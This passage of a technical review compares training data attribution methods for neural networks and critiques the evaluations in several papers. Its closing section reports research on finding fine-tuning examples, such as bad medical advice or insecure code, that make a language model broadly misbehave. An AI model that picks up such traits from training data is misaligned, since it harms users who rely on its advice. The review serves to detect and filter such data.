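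The ranking comes entirely from the second part, which is the last-layer influence function for the logit, computed at $w^*$ instead of $w^\dagger$. The method should therefore produce nearly the same lists as influence functions, and it does in the published examples. Sui and colleagues show the top four supporters and top four opponents for three test images under each method, and 22 of the 24 images listed for their method also appear in the matching list for influence functions.

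The new lists varied between test images. The four images that had shared their top three training images now had mostly different ones, although the same training image came first for two of them. Changing the step size from 0.0005 to 0.01 left the top three for one test image unchanged. The inverse Hessian probably explains the variation, because it magnifies the directions in which the training features vary little. These include any differences that remain within a class, which it magnifies whether they are meaningful or just noise.

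For the film reviews, the top matches often began with the same word as the test review, such as "This" or "I". Sui and colleagues read this as a clue to what the network had learned. One of the top matches for a very positive review opened by warning how bad the film was, though its label was positive.

After checking 40% of the CIFAR-10 training images, the new method found about 60 more flipped labels than representer points did, a gain of 3 percentage points. On the film reviews, the gain was about 35 labels, or 1 percentage point. The main benefit is therefore the more varied lists, and ordinary influence functions on the last layer already provide most of that variety.

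### What the class test misses

*Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) compares 14 ways of finding the training example most relevant to a prediction. Its class test checks whether that example belongs to the class the network predicted. The researchers argue that users would lose trust in a system that called an image a cat because it resembled a dog.

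A completely collapsed kernel with well-separated classes always passes this test because it returns an arbitrary training image of the predicted class. A program that looked up the predicted label and always returned the first training image with that label would also pass. Hanawa and colleagues present the test only as a minimal requirement, and Engel and colleagues consider it insufficient for judging whether a kernel reflects the network's behaviour.

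A harder test by Hanawa and colleagues involves distinctions that the labels don't contain. They randomly sorted the classes of a dataset into two groups, trained a network to tell only the groups apart, and checked whether the most relevant training example came from the same original class as the test input. For example, a cat and an airplane might belong to the same group, but the most relevant example for a cat should still be a cat.

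*Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA* reuses both tests and notes that choosing at random from the whole training set would score $1/C$. A fully collapsed kernel would score higher than this on the harder test because its selections would come from the right group. With ten classes in two groups of five, the score would be about 0.2.

Hanawa and colleagues ran the tests on two image, two text and two table datasets. Each run used 500 test inputs, and they repeated it ten times. Most of the networks were tiny, with fewer than 30,000 parameters. The average scores for five of the measures were:

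| Similarity | Same predicted class | Same original class |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine of raw inputs | 0.669 | 0.621 |
| Inner product of last-layer features | 0.579 | 0.284 |
| Cosine of last-layer features | 0.888 | 0.636 |
| Cosine of features from all hidden layers | 0.871 | 0.738 |
| GradCos over the whole network | 0.996 | 0.753 |

The last-layer cosine is good at finding the predicted class, but on the harder test it is barely better than comparing raw inputs. This comparison is rough because the averages for raw inputs also include logistic regression models, which have no hidden layers. A score of 0.636 is still well above what full collapse would give, so these small networks kept a good deal of information within each group.

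The plain inner product did far worse than the cosine. Hanawa and colleagues found that such measures tend to pick a few training examples with extremely long vectors, whatever the test input. P behaves the same way in the earlier example. The networks in their study may not have collapsed, though, so the problem can arise from long vectors alone.

On CIFAR-10, the last-layer cosine scored 0.78 on the class test with a small convolutional network and 1.00 with MobileNetV2, which has 2.2 million parameters. The larger network was also more accurate, at 89% against 72%. Collapse would produce a perfect score, but we would also expect one from any network that separates its classes well.

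### Using earlier layers

Collapse is most advanced at the end of the network, so one remedy is to take the features from an earlier layer. In *Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Boström and colleagues (2025) tried this with each of the 20 convolutional layers of a ResNet-18. For a test image, they found the $k$ training images with the highest cosine similarity at the chosen layer and predicted the most common label among them. These images are the explanation, and each counts for $1/k$ of the prediction.

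For a photograph of a blue car on a white background, the earliest layers retrieved images with similar colours and textures, often of things other than cars. Middle layers retrieved cars with similar hoods and headlights. At layers 18 to 20, the lower-ranked images included vehicles that looked quite different from the test image. Dong and colleagues conclude that deep layers reflect the category more than the details of the individual image, as expected from collapse.

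The choice of layer affected accuracy much more than the number of neighbours did. On MNIST and on a set of clothing images, middle layers gave the highest accuracy, sometimes higher than the network's own. On CIFAR-10, layers 16 and 19 came close to the network's accuracy, but accuracy fell sharply at layer 15, where the retrieved images came from several classes.

Dong and colleagues suggest that layer 15 generalises across classes. Another possible reason is the structure of a ResNet, in which each block adds a correction to a running total. In the standard layout, layer 15 computes only such a correction, whereas layers 16 and 19 are the first in their blocks and take the whole total as input. If this is the reason, the remedy is to take the features after the addition.

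An earlier layer restores detail, but the user has to choose the layer, and the most accurate one may not give the best explanations. Dong and colleagues illustrate their method with layer 14, which isn't one of the two that matched the network on CIFAR-10. The method also explains the nearest-neighbour classifier's predictions rather than the network's, and the two can disagree on many individual images even if they are equally accurate.

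Combining layers avoids having to choose one. In Hanawa and colleagues' tests, joining the features of all hidden layers raised the cosine's score for the original class from 0.636 to 0.738 and barely lowered its score for the predicted class. But the combined features failed another of their tests, which ranks the training examples with the trained network and again with a network that has random weights. The two rankings should have little in common. For a small MNIST network, their correlation was 0.78 with all layers and 0.24 with the last layer. Early layers probably preserve much of the similarity between inputs whether or not the network has learned anything. Engel and colleagues noticed something similar in their several-layer kernel, which was consistently sensitive to background pixels, though they caution that this may come from the layers they chose.

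### Using gradients

Gradients over the whole network can separate inputs that the last layer can't, as in the earlier example with two ReLU units. GradCos was the only measure that did well on all of Hanawa and colleagues' tests. Its near-perfect class score comes largely from the error cosine, which tends to be higher when the two labels match. The error cosine alone scored around chance on the harder test, so the finer distinctions must come from the rest of the gradient. GradCos would lose those distinctions in a collapsed network if it were restricted to the last layer.

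In a visual comparison by Engel and colleagues, the trace NTK retrieved more relevant images than the last-layer kernel. They believe neural collapse explains the difference, because the last-layer kernel uses only the final features, while the NTK uses gradients from every layer.

This explanation is plausible, but the researchers didn't measure collapse in their networks, and they judged for themselves which images were relevant. One could test it directly by saving the network at several points in the terminal phase of training and checking whether the last-layer kernel's matches get worse as the variation within classes shrinks, while the NTK's matches stay good. The failure to detect yellow squares doesn't support the explanation, because the features of the marked images evidently hadn't merged with those of ordinary deer images.

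Gradients take far more computation than last-layer features. Stopping training early would avoid that extra computation but give up some accuracy. In 18 of the 21 combinations of network and dataset that Papyan and colleagues tested, accuracy on test images was higher at the end of training than when the training error first reached zero. The median gain was 0.35 percentage points.

### HD-Explain

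*Data-centric Prediction Explanation via Kernelized Stein Discrepancy* (Sarvmaili, Sajjad and Wu, 2024; ICLR 2025) introduces HD-Explain, a method that compares inputs without using last-layer features or parameter gradients. It builds on kernelized Stein discrepancy, which measures how far a set of data points is from a probability distribution by averaging, over pairs of points, a kernel that depends on the distribution. HD-Explain uses the trained network as the distribution and looks up the training examples with the highest kernel values for a test input.

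Each data point $a$ consists of an input and a label, and for a test input the label is the predicted class. Write $s_a$ for the derivative of the log-probability of $a$ with respect to the data point itself. It consists of the derivatives of the label's log-probability with respect to the pixels, followed by the log-probabilities of all the classes. With an ordinary kernel $k$ on the data points, the new kernel is

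$$\kappa(a,b) = k(a,b)\, s_a\cdot s_b + s_a\cdot\nabla_b k(a,b) + s_b\cdot\nabla_a k(a,b) + \sum_j \frac{\partial^2 k(a,b)}{\partial a_j\,\partial b_j}$$

Two images of dogs with identical last-layer features have the same log-probabilities, but the derivatives with respect to their pixels can differ, so HD-Explain's kernel can still distinguish them. Sarvmaili and colleagues report that HD-Explain gives more precise and consistent explanations than influence functions, representer points and TracIn, with less computation, on CIFAR-10, images of house numbers and two sets of medical images.

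The derivation is not fully rigorous. A classifier gives probabilities for labels, not for images, so Sarvmaili and colleagues assume that all images in the dataset are equally likely and set the corresponding derivative to zero. They acknowledge that this may look hasty, but defend it because the method only compares valid images. They also treat the label as a continuous variable.

Sarvmaili and colleagues also count low storage as an advantage of HD-Explain over representer points, but this depends on how the representer points are stored. HD-Explain needs 3,082 numbers for each CIFAR-10 image, one per pixel value and one per class. They assume that representer points need as many numbers per image as the last layer has parameters, which is 5,120 for a ResNet-18. Storing the features and the example weights separately takes only 522. For the medical images, which are 128 by 128 pixels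 in colour, HD-Explain needs more than 49,000 numbers each.

The last term of the kernel doesn't involve the network. With a base kernel that compares pixels, two photographs can therefore score as similar partly because they look alike, even if the network treats them differently.

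## What happens when the chosen examples are removed and the model is retrained

Hanawa and colleagues' class tests check whether a retrieved training example looks appropriate, but not whether the prediction depended on it. Case deletion tests that dependence by retraining the network without the examples that a method ranks highest.

### The case-deletion protocol

Yeh and colleagues, in their 2022 paper on language data, run the test in both directions. Let $p(x_t;\theta)$ be the network's output for the correct class of a test input $x_t$, and $\theta$ the parameters after training on all the data. Write $\theta_{+k}$ for the parameters after training without the $k$ strongest supporting examples, and $\theta_{-k}$ for those after training without the $k$ strongest opposing ones. The two scores are

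$$\mathrm{DEL}_+(k) = \mathbb{E}\big[p(x_t;\theta_{+k}) - p(x_t;\theta)\big], \qquad \mathrm{DEL}_-(k) = \mathbb{E}\big[p(x_t;\theta_{-k}) - p(x_t;\theta)\big]$$

where the expectation is an average over several retrainings. A good method makes the first score strongly negative and the second strongly positive. Averaging each score over several values of $k$ gives one number per method. For example, suppose the output is 0.80 with all the data, and falls to 0.78, 0.70 and 0.62 without the top 10, 50 and 100 supporters. The three scores are −0.02, −0.10 and −0.18, and their average is −0.10.

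Koh and Liang removed examples one at a time instead. This works for a penalised last layer on frozen features, because its loss has a single minimum, but training a whole network gives slightly different parameters on every run, and this variation can hide the effect of a single example. Suppose removing one example lowers a probability by 0.001, while the probability varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.02. If we compare the averages of $R$ runs with the example and $R$ runs without it, the standard error of the difference is $0.02\sqrt{2/R}$. Reducing this to half the effect takes 3,200 runs of each kind. If removing 100 such examples lowers the probability by 0.1, ten runs of each kind give a standard error of about 0.009, which is small enough to detect the effect.

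Sindlinger and colleagues cite evidence for this sensitivity to randomness. They also cite evidence that removing examples one at a time can miss the effect of a group, such as two copies of the same photograph.

When a group is removed, it also can't be told from the score which of its members mattered. Group removal takes a lot of computation as well. Yeh and colleagues tested six methods on 40 comments, with ten removal sizes, two directions and ten retrainings each, which required 48,000 fine-tuning runs of a small language model. At 10 to 20 minutes per run, that is 8,000 to 16,000 hours on one graphics processor.

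### Separating the weights from the kernel

Tsai and colleagues ran case deletion on two image datasets and two text datasets, each reduced to two classes with about 6,000 training examples per class. They used convolutional networks with only three layers. The image networks had about 95,000 parameters and the text networks about 1.6 million, more than 90% of them in the word embeddings, the vectors that represent individual words. For each method, they removed only opposing examples, up to 10% of the training set, and averaged the rise in the network's output. The results cover ten test inputs for each of 50 image networks or 200 text networks. Many of the scores are above 1, so they are presumably changes in a logit rather than a probability.

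The experiments allow a comparison in two steps. The first step replaces the representer-point weights, which come from a fitted copy, with tracked weights, which sum each example's errors during training. The second step replaces the last-layer kernel with the trained NTK.

| Dataset | Representer points | Last-layer kernel, tracked weights | NTK, tracked weights | Gain from weights | Gain from kernel |
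|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1.65 | 2.26 | 3.26 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| MNIST | 2.51 | 3.44 | 3.52 | 0.93 | 0.08 |
| Toxicity (online comments) | 0.37 | 1.34 | 2.08 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| AGnews (news articles) | 0.86 | 2.14 | 2.56 | 1.28 | 0.42 |

On three of the four datasets, most of the gain comes from the weights. The scores have 95% intervals of ±0.13 to ±0.48, so the kernel's gain on MNIST could easily be chance, and on Toxicity the two gains are too similar to tell which is larger.

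CIFAR-10 is an apparent exception, but the result depends on which change comes first. Tsai and colleagues also combined the NTK with weights from a fitted copy, and this combination scored 2.27 on CIFAR-10. Changing the kernel first adds 0.62, and changing the weights then adds 0.99. Averaged over the two orders, each contributes about 0.8. On MNIST, changing the kernel first lowers the score from 2.51 to 1.88, and tracked weights then raise it to 3.52. The text networks had too many parameters to run the same check.

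Tracked weights can do well even with a poor kernel. With an NTK computed at the network's random starting parameters, they scored higher than representer points on every dataset except CIFAR-10. On AGnews, tracked weights scored 1.81 and representer points scored 0.86. Learned features still help, since the trained last-layer kernel with tracked weights did better than the untrained NTK with tracked weights on all four datasets.

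Tsai and colleagues suggest that tracked weights work better because the loss flattens as training converges, which leaves little information in the final gradients. This fits the earlier results, where TracIn found wrong labels that the network had since memorised.

Their explanation for the weak results of influence functions on text is less convincing. They suggest that the cause may be computing the influence-function kernel from the last layer alone, but the plain last-layer kernel used the same layer and scored higher. With tracked weights, the plain kernel scored 1.34 on Toxicity and 2.14 on AGnews, while the influence-function kernel scored 0.42 and 0.92. The main difference between the two kernels is the inverse Hessian, which would make the ranking worse if the directions it magnifies contain mostly noise.

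A change in class balance may also contribute to the scores. If the last hidden layer uses ReLU, every opposing example under the last-layer kernel with tracked weights belongs to the other class. Removing 10% of the training set then removes 1,200 of that class's 6,000 examples, which by itself favours the remaining class. The random baseline draws from both classes, so it doesn't control for this. The imbalance corresponds to a change of only about $\ln(6000/4800) \approx 0.22$ in the difference between the logits, so it is unlikely to explain scores of 1.34 to 3.44. A random baseline drawn only from the other class would control for it.

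Tsai and colleagues removed only opposing examples, so their results don't show whether the top supporting examples mattered. Users of these methods usually look at the top supporting examples first.

### Cancellation in the last layer

In 2022, Yeh and colleagues had argued that the last layer itself is the problem, at least in language models. Almost every training example uses the last layer's weights, and different examples push those weights in different directions. Many examples can then have large scores even though their effects mostly cancel out, which makes it hard to pick out the ones that matter. To measure this, they define the cancellation ratio of a set of parameters $W$:

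$$C(W) = \frac{\sum_k \sum_i \eta_k\,\big\lVert \partial L_i / \partial W_k \big\rVert}{\sum_k \lVert W_{k+1} - W_k \rVert}$$

Here $k$ runs over checkpoints, $i$ runs over training examples, and $\eta_k$ is the step size. The numerator adds up the sizes of the changes that individual examples contribute to the parameters, and the denominator adds up how far the parameters move. If three examples contribute changes of 3, −2 and 1 to a single parameter, the sizes add up to 6 but the parameter moves by only 2, so the ratio is 3.

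They trained a small convolutional network on AGnews, this time with all four news categories, and computed TracIn scores from one layer at a time. The deletion scores here are changes in the output for the correct class.

| Layer used | Cancellation ratio | After removing supporters | After removing opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (word embeddings) | 1,863 | −0.077 | 0.045 |
| Second | 2,019 | −0.075 | 0.022 |
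| Third | 3,126 | 0.012 | 0.006 |
| Last | 2,966 | −0.016 | −0.032 |
| All | 2,368 | −0.065 | 0.046 |

The two layers with less cancellation have better deletion scores. With the last layer, removing the supposed opponents even lowered the output. But all four layers come from one network, and cancellation mostly increases with depth, so any other property that changes with depth could explain the pattern just as well.

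Their other measurement seems to conflict with the cancellation ratios. The average cosine between the gradients of two test examples rose from 0.035 in the first layer to 0.23 in the last, which they interpret as a sign that examples share more of the later layers' "logic". But gradients that point in similar directions cancel less. For many gradients of equal length with an average cosine of $c$, the sum of the lengths divided by the length of the sum is about $1/\sqrt{c}$, or 5.3 for the first layer and 2.1 for the last. The conflict may arise because the cosines come from test examples and the cancellation ratios from training examples.

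Cancellation is also normal in a trained network. At a stationary point without a regularization penalty, the training gradients sum to zero in every layer. The representer theorem relies on a similar balance.

The evidence on bias parameters is clearer. The same network's 102 biases had a cancellation ratio of 16,789, compared with 2,555 for the other weights outside the embeddings. Leaving the biases out of TracIn changed the deletion score from −0.036 to −0.065 for supporters and from 0.011 to 0.046 for opponents. (The paper's text swaps these two labels, but its table is correct.) Since a last-layer bias adds 1 to every similarity, removing it should make the ranking more specific to the test input.

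Yeh and colleagues also noticed that last-layer TracIn often gave different test inputs the same top supporters. They suspect that the training examples' errors dominate the scores, which would produce the kind of fixed ranking that Sui and colleagues found for representer points. The repetition explains the poor deletion scores more directly than cancellation does, because a list that hardly depends on the test input is unlikely to contain the examples that most affect the model's prediction for that input.

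### TracIn on word embeddings

Their alternative, TracIn-WE, applies TracIn to the word embeddings. Write $E_w$ for the embedding of word $w$. Leaving out the sum over checkpoints, the score is

$$\text{TracIn-WE}(i,t) = \sum_{w \,\in\, x_i \cap x_t} \frac{\partial L_i}{\partial E_w}\cdot\frac{\partial L_t}{\partial E_w}$$

Only words that appear in both texts contribute, because a text has no gradient for words it doesn't contain. This keeps the calculation manageable even for BERT-base, whose embeddings have 23 million parameters. TracIn-WE corresponds to the first layer's part of the NTK, multiplied by the errors on the two texts, and leaves out the last-layer kernel.

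The gradients reflect context as well as matching words, because they reach the embeddings through all the layers above. Yeh and colleagues show this with sentence pairs in which a model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first. For the word "not", the gradient similarity was 0.34 between two pairs that used it for an ordinary negation and had the same label. It was −0.12 when the labels differed, and −0.05 when one of the pairs used "not" in "not only".

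The score can also be split into contributions from individual words. One harmless training comment about "lazy" users who should "end it" counted against the predictions for two toxic test comments. "Lazy" accounted for most of the score for the first test comment, and "end" accounted for most of it for the second.

They then fine-tuned a small version of BERT on 50,000 examples from each of two datasets and removed 10 to 100 of them at a time. To check how much simple word matching could achieve, they included a score that multiplies a standard measure of word overlap by the model's errors on the two texts being compared.

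| Method | Toxicity, supporters | Toxicity, opponents | AGnews, supporters | AGnews, opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions, last layer | −0.008 | 0.014 | −0.018 | 0.033 |
| Representer points | −0.008 | 0.021 | −0.016 | 0.028 |
| TracIn, last layer | −0.013 | 0.023 | −0.021 | 0.028 |
| Word overlap times errors | −0.067 | 0.063 | −0.090 | 0.072 |
| TracIn-WE | −0.100 | 0.149 | −0.166 | 0.130 |

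The standard deviations are between 0.003 and 0.007, so the gaps between the last-layer methods and TracIn-WE are far too large to be due to chance. Word overlap also beats all three last-layer methods. It uses the same error factors as last-layer TracIn, so the last-layer similarity was worse at finding influential texts than counting shared words.

On MNLI, a larger set of sentence pairs, removing the examples chosen by word overlap had almost no effect. A version of TracIn-WE that keeps only the ten words with the largest gradients in each text scored −0.198 and 0.169, while last-layer TracIn scored 0.006 and 0.026. The evidence from RoBERTa, another language model, is much weaker than the paper suggests. On Toxicity, TracIn-WE scored −0.030 and 0.033 and last-layer influence functions scored −0.011 and 0.023, with standard deviations of about 0.02.

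TracIn-WE also depends heavily on shared words. In one test, Yeh and colleagues restricted every method to the 5,000 training comments that shared the least vocabulary with the test comment. Removing the chosen comments then made no difference with any method unless the embeddings were frozen during training. With frozen embeddings, TracIn-WE scored −0.018 and 0.026, which was better than the last-layer methods but much worse than its usual scores. It is also slower, taking about 50 times as long as last-layer TracIn to score one pair of texts on the small AGnews network.

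The last layer does much worse in these results than in Tsai and colleagues' experiments. On Toxicity and AGnews, their last-layer kernel with tracked weights reached 64% and 84% of the NTK's score, whereas last-layer TracIn on BERT reached only 13 to 22% of TracIn-WE's. The number of removed examples may explain part of the difference. A rough ranking can still do well when 1,200 of 12,000 examples are removed, but removing 100 of 50,000 requires a much more precise one. The models also differ, since BERT learns most of its features before fine-tuning.

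Yeh and colleagues limit their claim to models trained as a whole to produce a single classification score. They caution that it may not hold for generative tasks or when fine-tuning changes only the last layer.

### A reply from 2025

Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, argue that cancellation doesn't predict which layers give good scores. Their theorem concerns one mislabelled training example and one clean one. Suppose a set of parameters $\theta$ has little cancellation, while the two examples' updates to another set, $\omega$, cancel almost completely. Then, for some validation example, TracIn separates the mislabelled example from the clean one better with $\theta$ and $\omega$ together than with $\theta$ alone.

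To see why, suppose the two examples' gradients for $\omega$ are $g$ and $-g$. They cancel exactly, so the ratio is infinite. If a validation example has the gradient $h$, the scores from $\omega$ are $g\cdot h$ and $-g\cdot h$, which differ by $2\,g\cdot h$. The gradients cancel because they point in opposite directions, which also lets $\omega$ distinguish the two examples. However, the theorem guarantees this for only one validation example, and for another, $\omega$ might shrink the gap. The theorem therefore shows that parameters with high cancellation don't always do harm, but leaves open whether they usually do.

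The researchers tested four language models, from RoBERTa-Large with 355 million parameters to Mistral 7B. For each of eight language tasks, they took up to 4,500 training examples, flipped 20% of the labels, and fine-tuned the model with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. They then scored each training example by its average influence on 500 validation examples, removed the 30% with the lowest scores, and retrained. They measured the retrained model's accuracy on test data over ten random seeds.

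Word embeddings again had the least cancellation. But across the three influence methods applied to several layers, the correlation between cancellation and final accuracy was only between −0.1 and 0.3. In Llama-3.2 1B, for example, the classification head, which includes the last layer, had a cancellation ratio of 3.1, almost as low as the embeddings' 2.9, but gave the worst results of any layer.

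The table shows how often each part of the model beat the others when Vitel and Chhabra compared them using TracIn on the same dataset and seed.

| Part used for TracIn | RoBERTa-Large | Llama-3.2 1B | Qwen-2.5 1.5B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Attention layers, first quarter | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| Attention layers, second quarter | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
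| Attention layers, third quarter | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| Attention layers, last quarter | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Classification head | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

The paper's title is therefore misleading about the last layer. The head came last or tied for last with every model in the table, which is consistent with the 2022 results. The paper differs from those results on the best layers, because early or middle attention layers generally did better than the embeddings in the three larger models. The best choice also depended on the method. DataInf, an influence function designed for LoRA, did best with the last quarter of RoBERTa's attention layers but the second quarter of Mistral's. With Llama, no combination of layer and method did better than removing 30% of the examples at random.

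Vitel and Chhabra also found that the last layer's poor results were partly due to averaging the scores over validation examples. They tried a voting rule in which each correctly classified validation example gives $k$ votes to the training example with the lowest influence, $k-1$ votes to the next, and so on. The training examples with the most votes are then removed. This rule uses only the order of the scores, so a few very large values can't dominate. With voting, TracIn on Mistral's head rose from 12th place to joint first among all combinations of layer and method, and on RoBERTa's head from 10th to 2nd. The last layer evidently had useful information about which labels were wrong, but averaging had hidden it.

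Voting doesn't always help, and on Mistral it made cosine scores worse. But it did make the quality of a ranking easier to predict without retraining. For this prediction, Vitel and Chhabra propose the noise detection rate, the share of flipped labels that fall among the 30% of examples with the lowest scores. Its correlation with final accuracy was between 0.4 and 0.7 for averaged scores and reached 0.9 with voting. Computing this rate requires knowing which labels are wrong.

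This experiment doesn't directly contradict the one from 2022, because Yeh and colleagues removed a few examples to change one prediction, while Vitel and Chhabra removed nearly a third of the data to improve average accuracy. A method can be good at finding mislabeled examples without identifying the examples behind a particular prediction. The newer test may also put the embeddings at a disadvantage. Vitel and Chhabra froze them during fine-tuning, so the embeddings' scores describe updates that never happened.

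### Hidden states and gradients in 2026

More recent work on large language models examines whether hidden states, which take little computation, can replace gradients. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compares 12 methods, one of which is the inner product of the final layer's hidden states at the last token of each text. This is close to a last-layer kernel without example weights. Schoenegger and Roth fine-tuned seven models of up to 8 billion parameters on five datasets with LoRA and compared how the methods ranked 1,000 training documents from each dataset.

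Methods that used hidden states mostly disagreed with methods that used gradients. The researchers also tested whether the difference between two documents' scores under one method could predict which document another method would rank higher. Random guessing would be right half the time. Predictions from one gradient-based method to another were right more than 75% of the time, but predictions between hidden-state and gradient-based methods were right at most 65% of the time.

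For one maths problem with a step-by-step solution, the documents with the most similar gradients also broke problems into steps, while those with the most similar hidden states didn't. Schoenegger and Roth didn't remove documents and retrain, so their results show that the two methods differ, but not which is right. The hidden-state method also leaves out the error factor, so some of the disagreement may come from that omission rather than from the choice of layer.

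Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, did retrain. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets in which half of the examples were harmful or wrong, such as bad medical advice or code with security flaws. Training on such narrow material can make a model behave badly in general, and another language model rated how "evil" the results were on a scale from 0 to 100. The simplest method they tested, Vector Filter, takes the inner product of a training example's hidden state with a direction $v$ that represents the trait:

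$$\text{score}(x_i) = v \cdot a(x_i)$$

where $a(x_i)$ is the hidden state at a chosen layer. This has the same form as a feature similarity, with $v$ in place of the test input's features. Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds, compared with 1,161 seconds for influence functions, even without counting the work of inverting the Hessian.

Methods that used only hidden states did better than influence functions when the training data resembled the situations used to test the trait, as with medical advice and opinions. These methods were much less reliable when the training data was very different. On a dataset of maths problems with wrong solutions, Vector Filter sometimes completely failed to identify the harmful examples. Concept Influence, which uses $v$ together with gradients, did best on all four datasets.

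Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on a collection of real conversations, on which Vector Filter had the best overall results. Training on all of the data raised the model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67, but also raised its "evil" rating from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% that Vector Filter ranked as safest gave the same instruction score with an "evil" rating of 0.8. The main experiments support using hidden states for some kinds of filtering, but they don't show that the last layer works best, because they don't compare layers.
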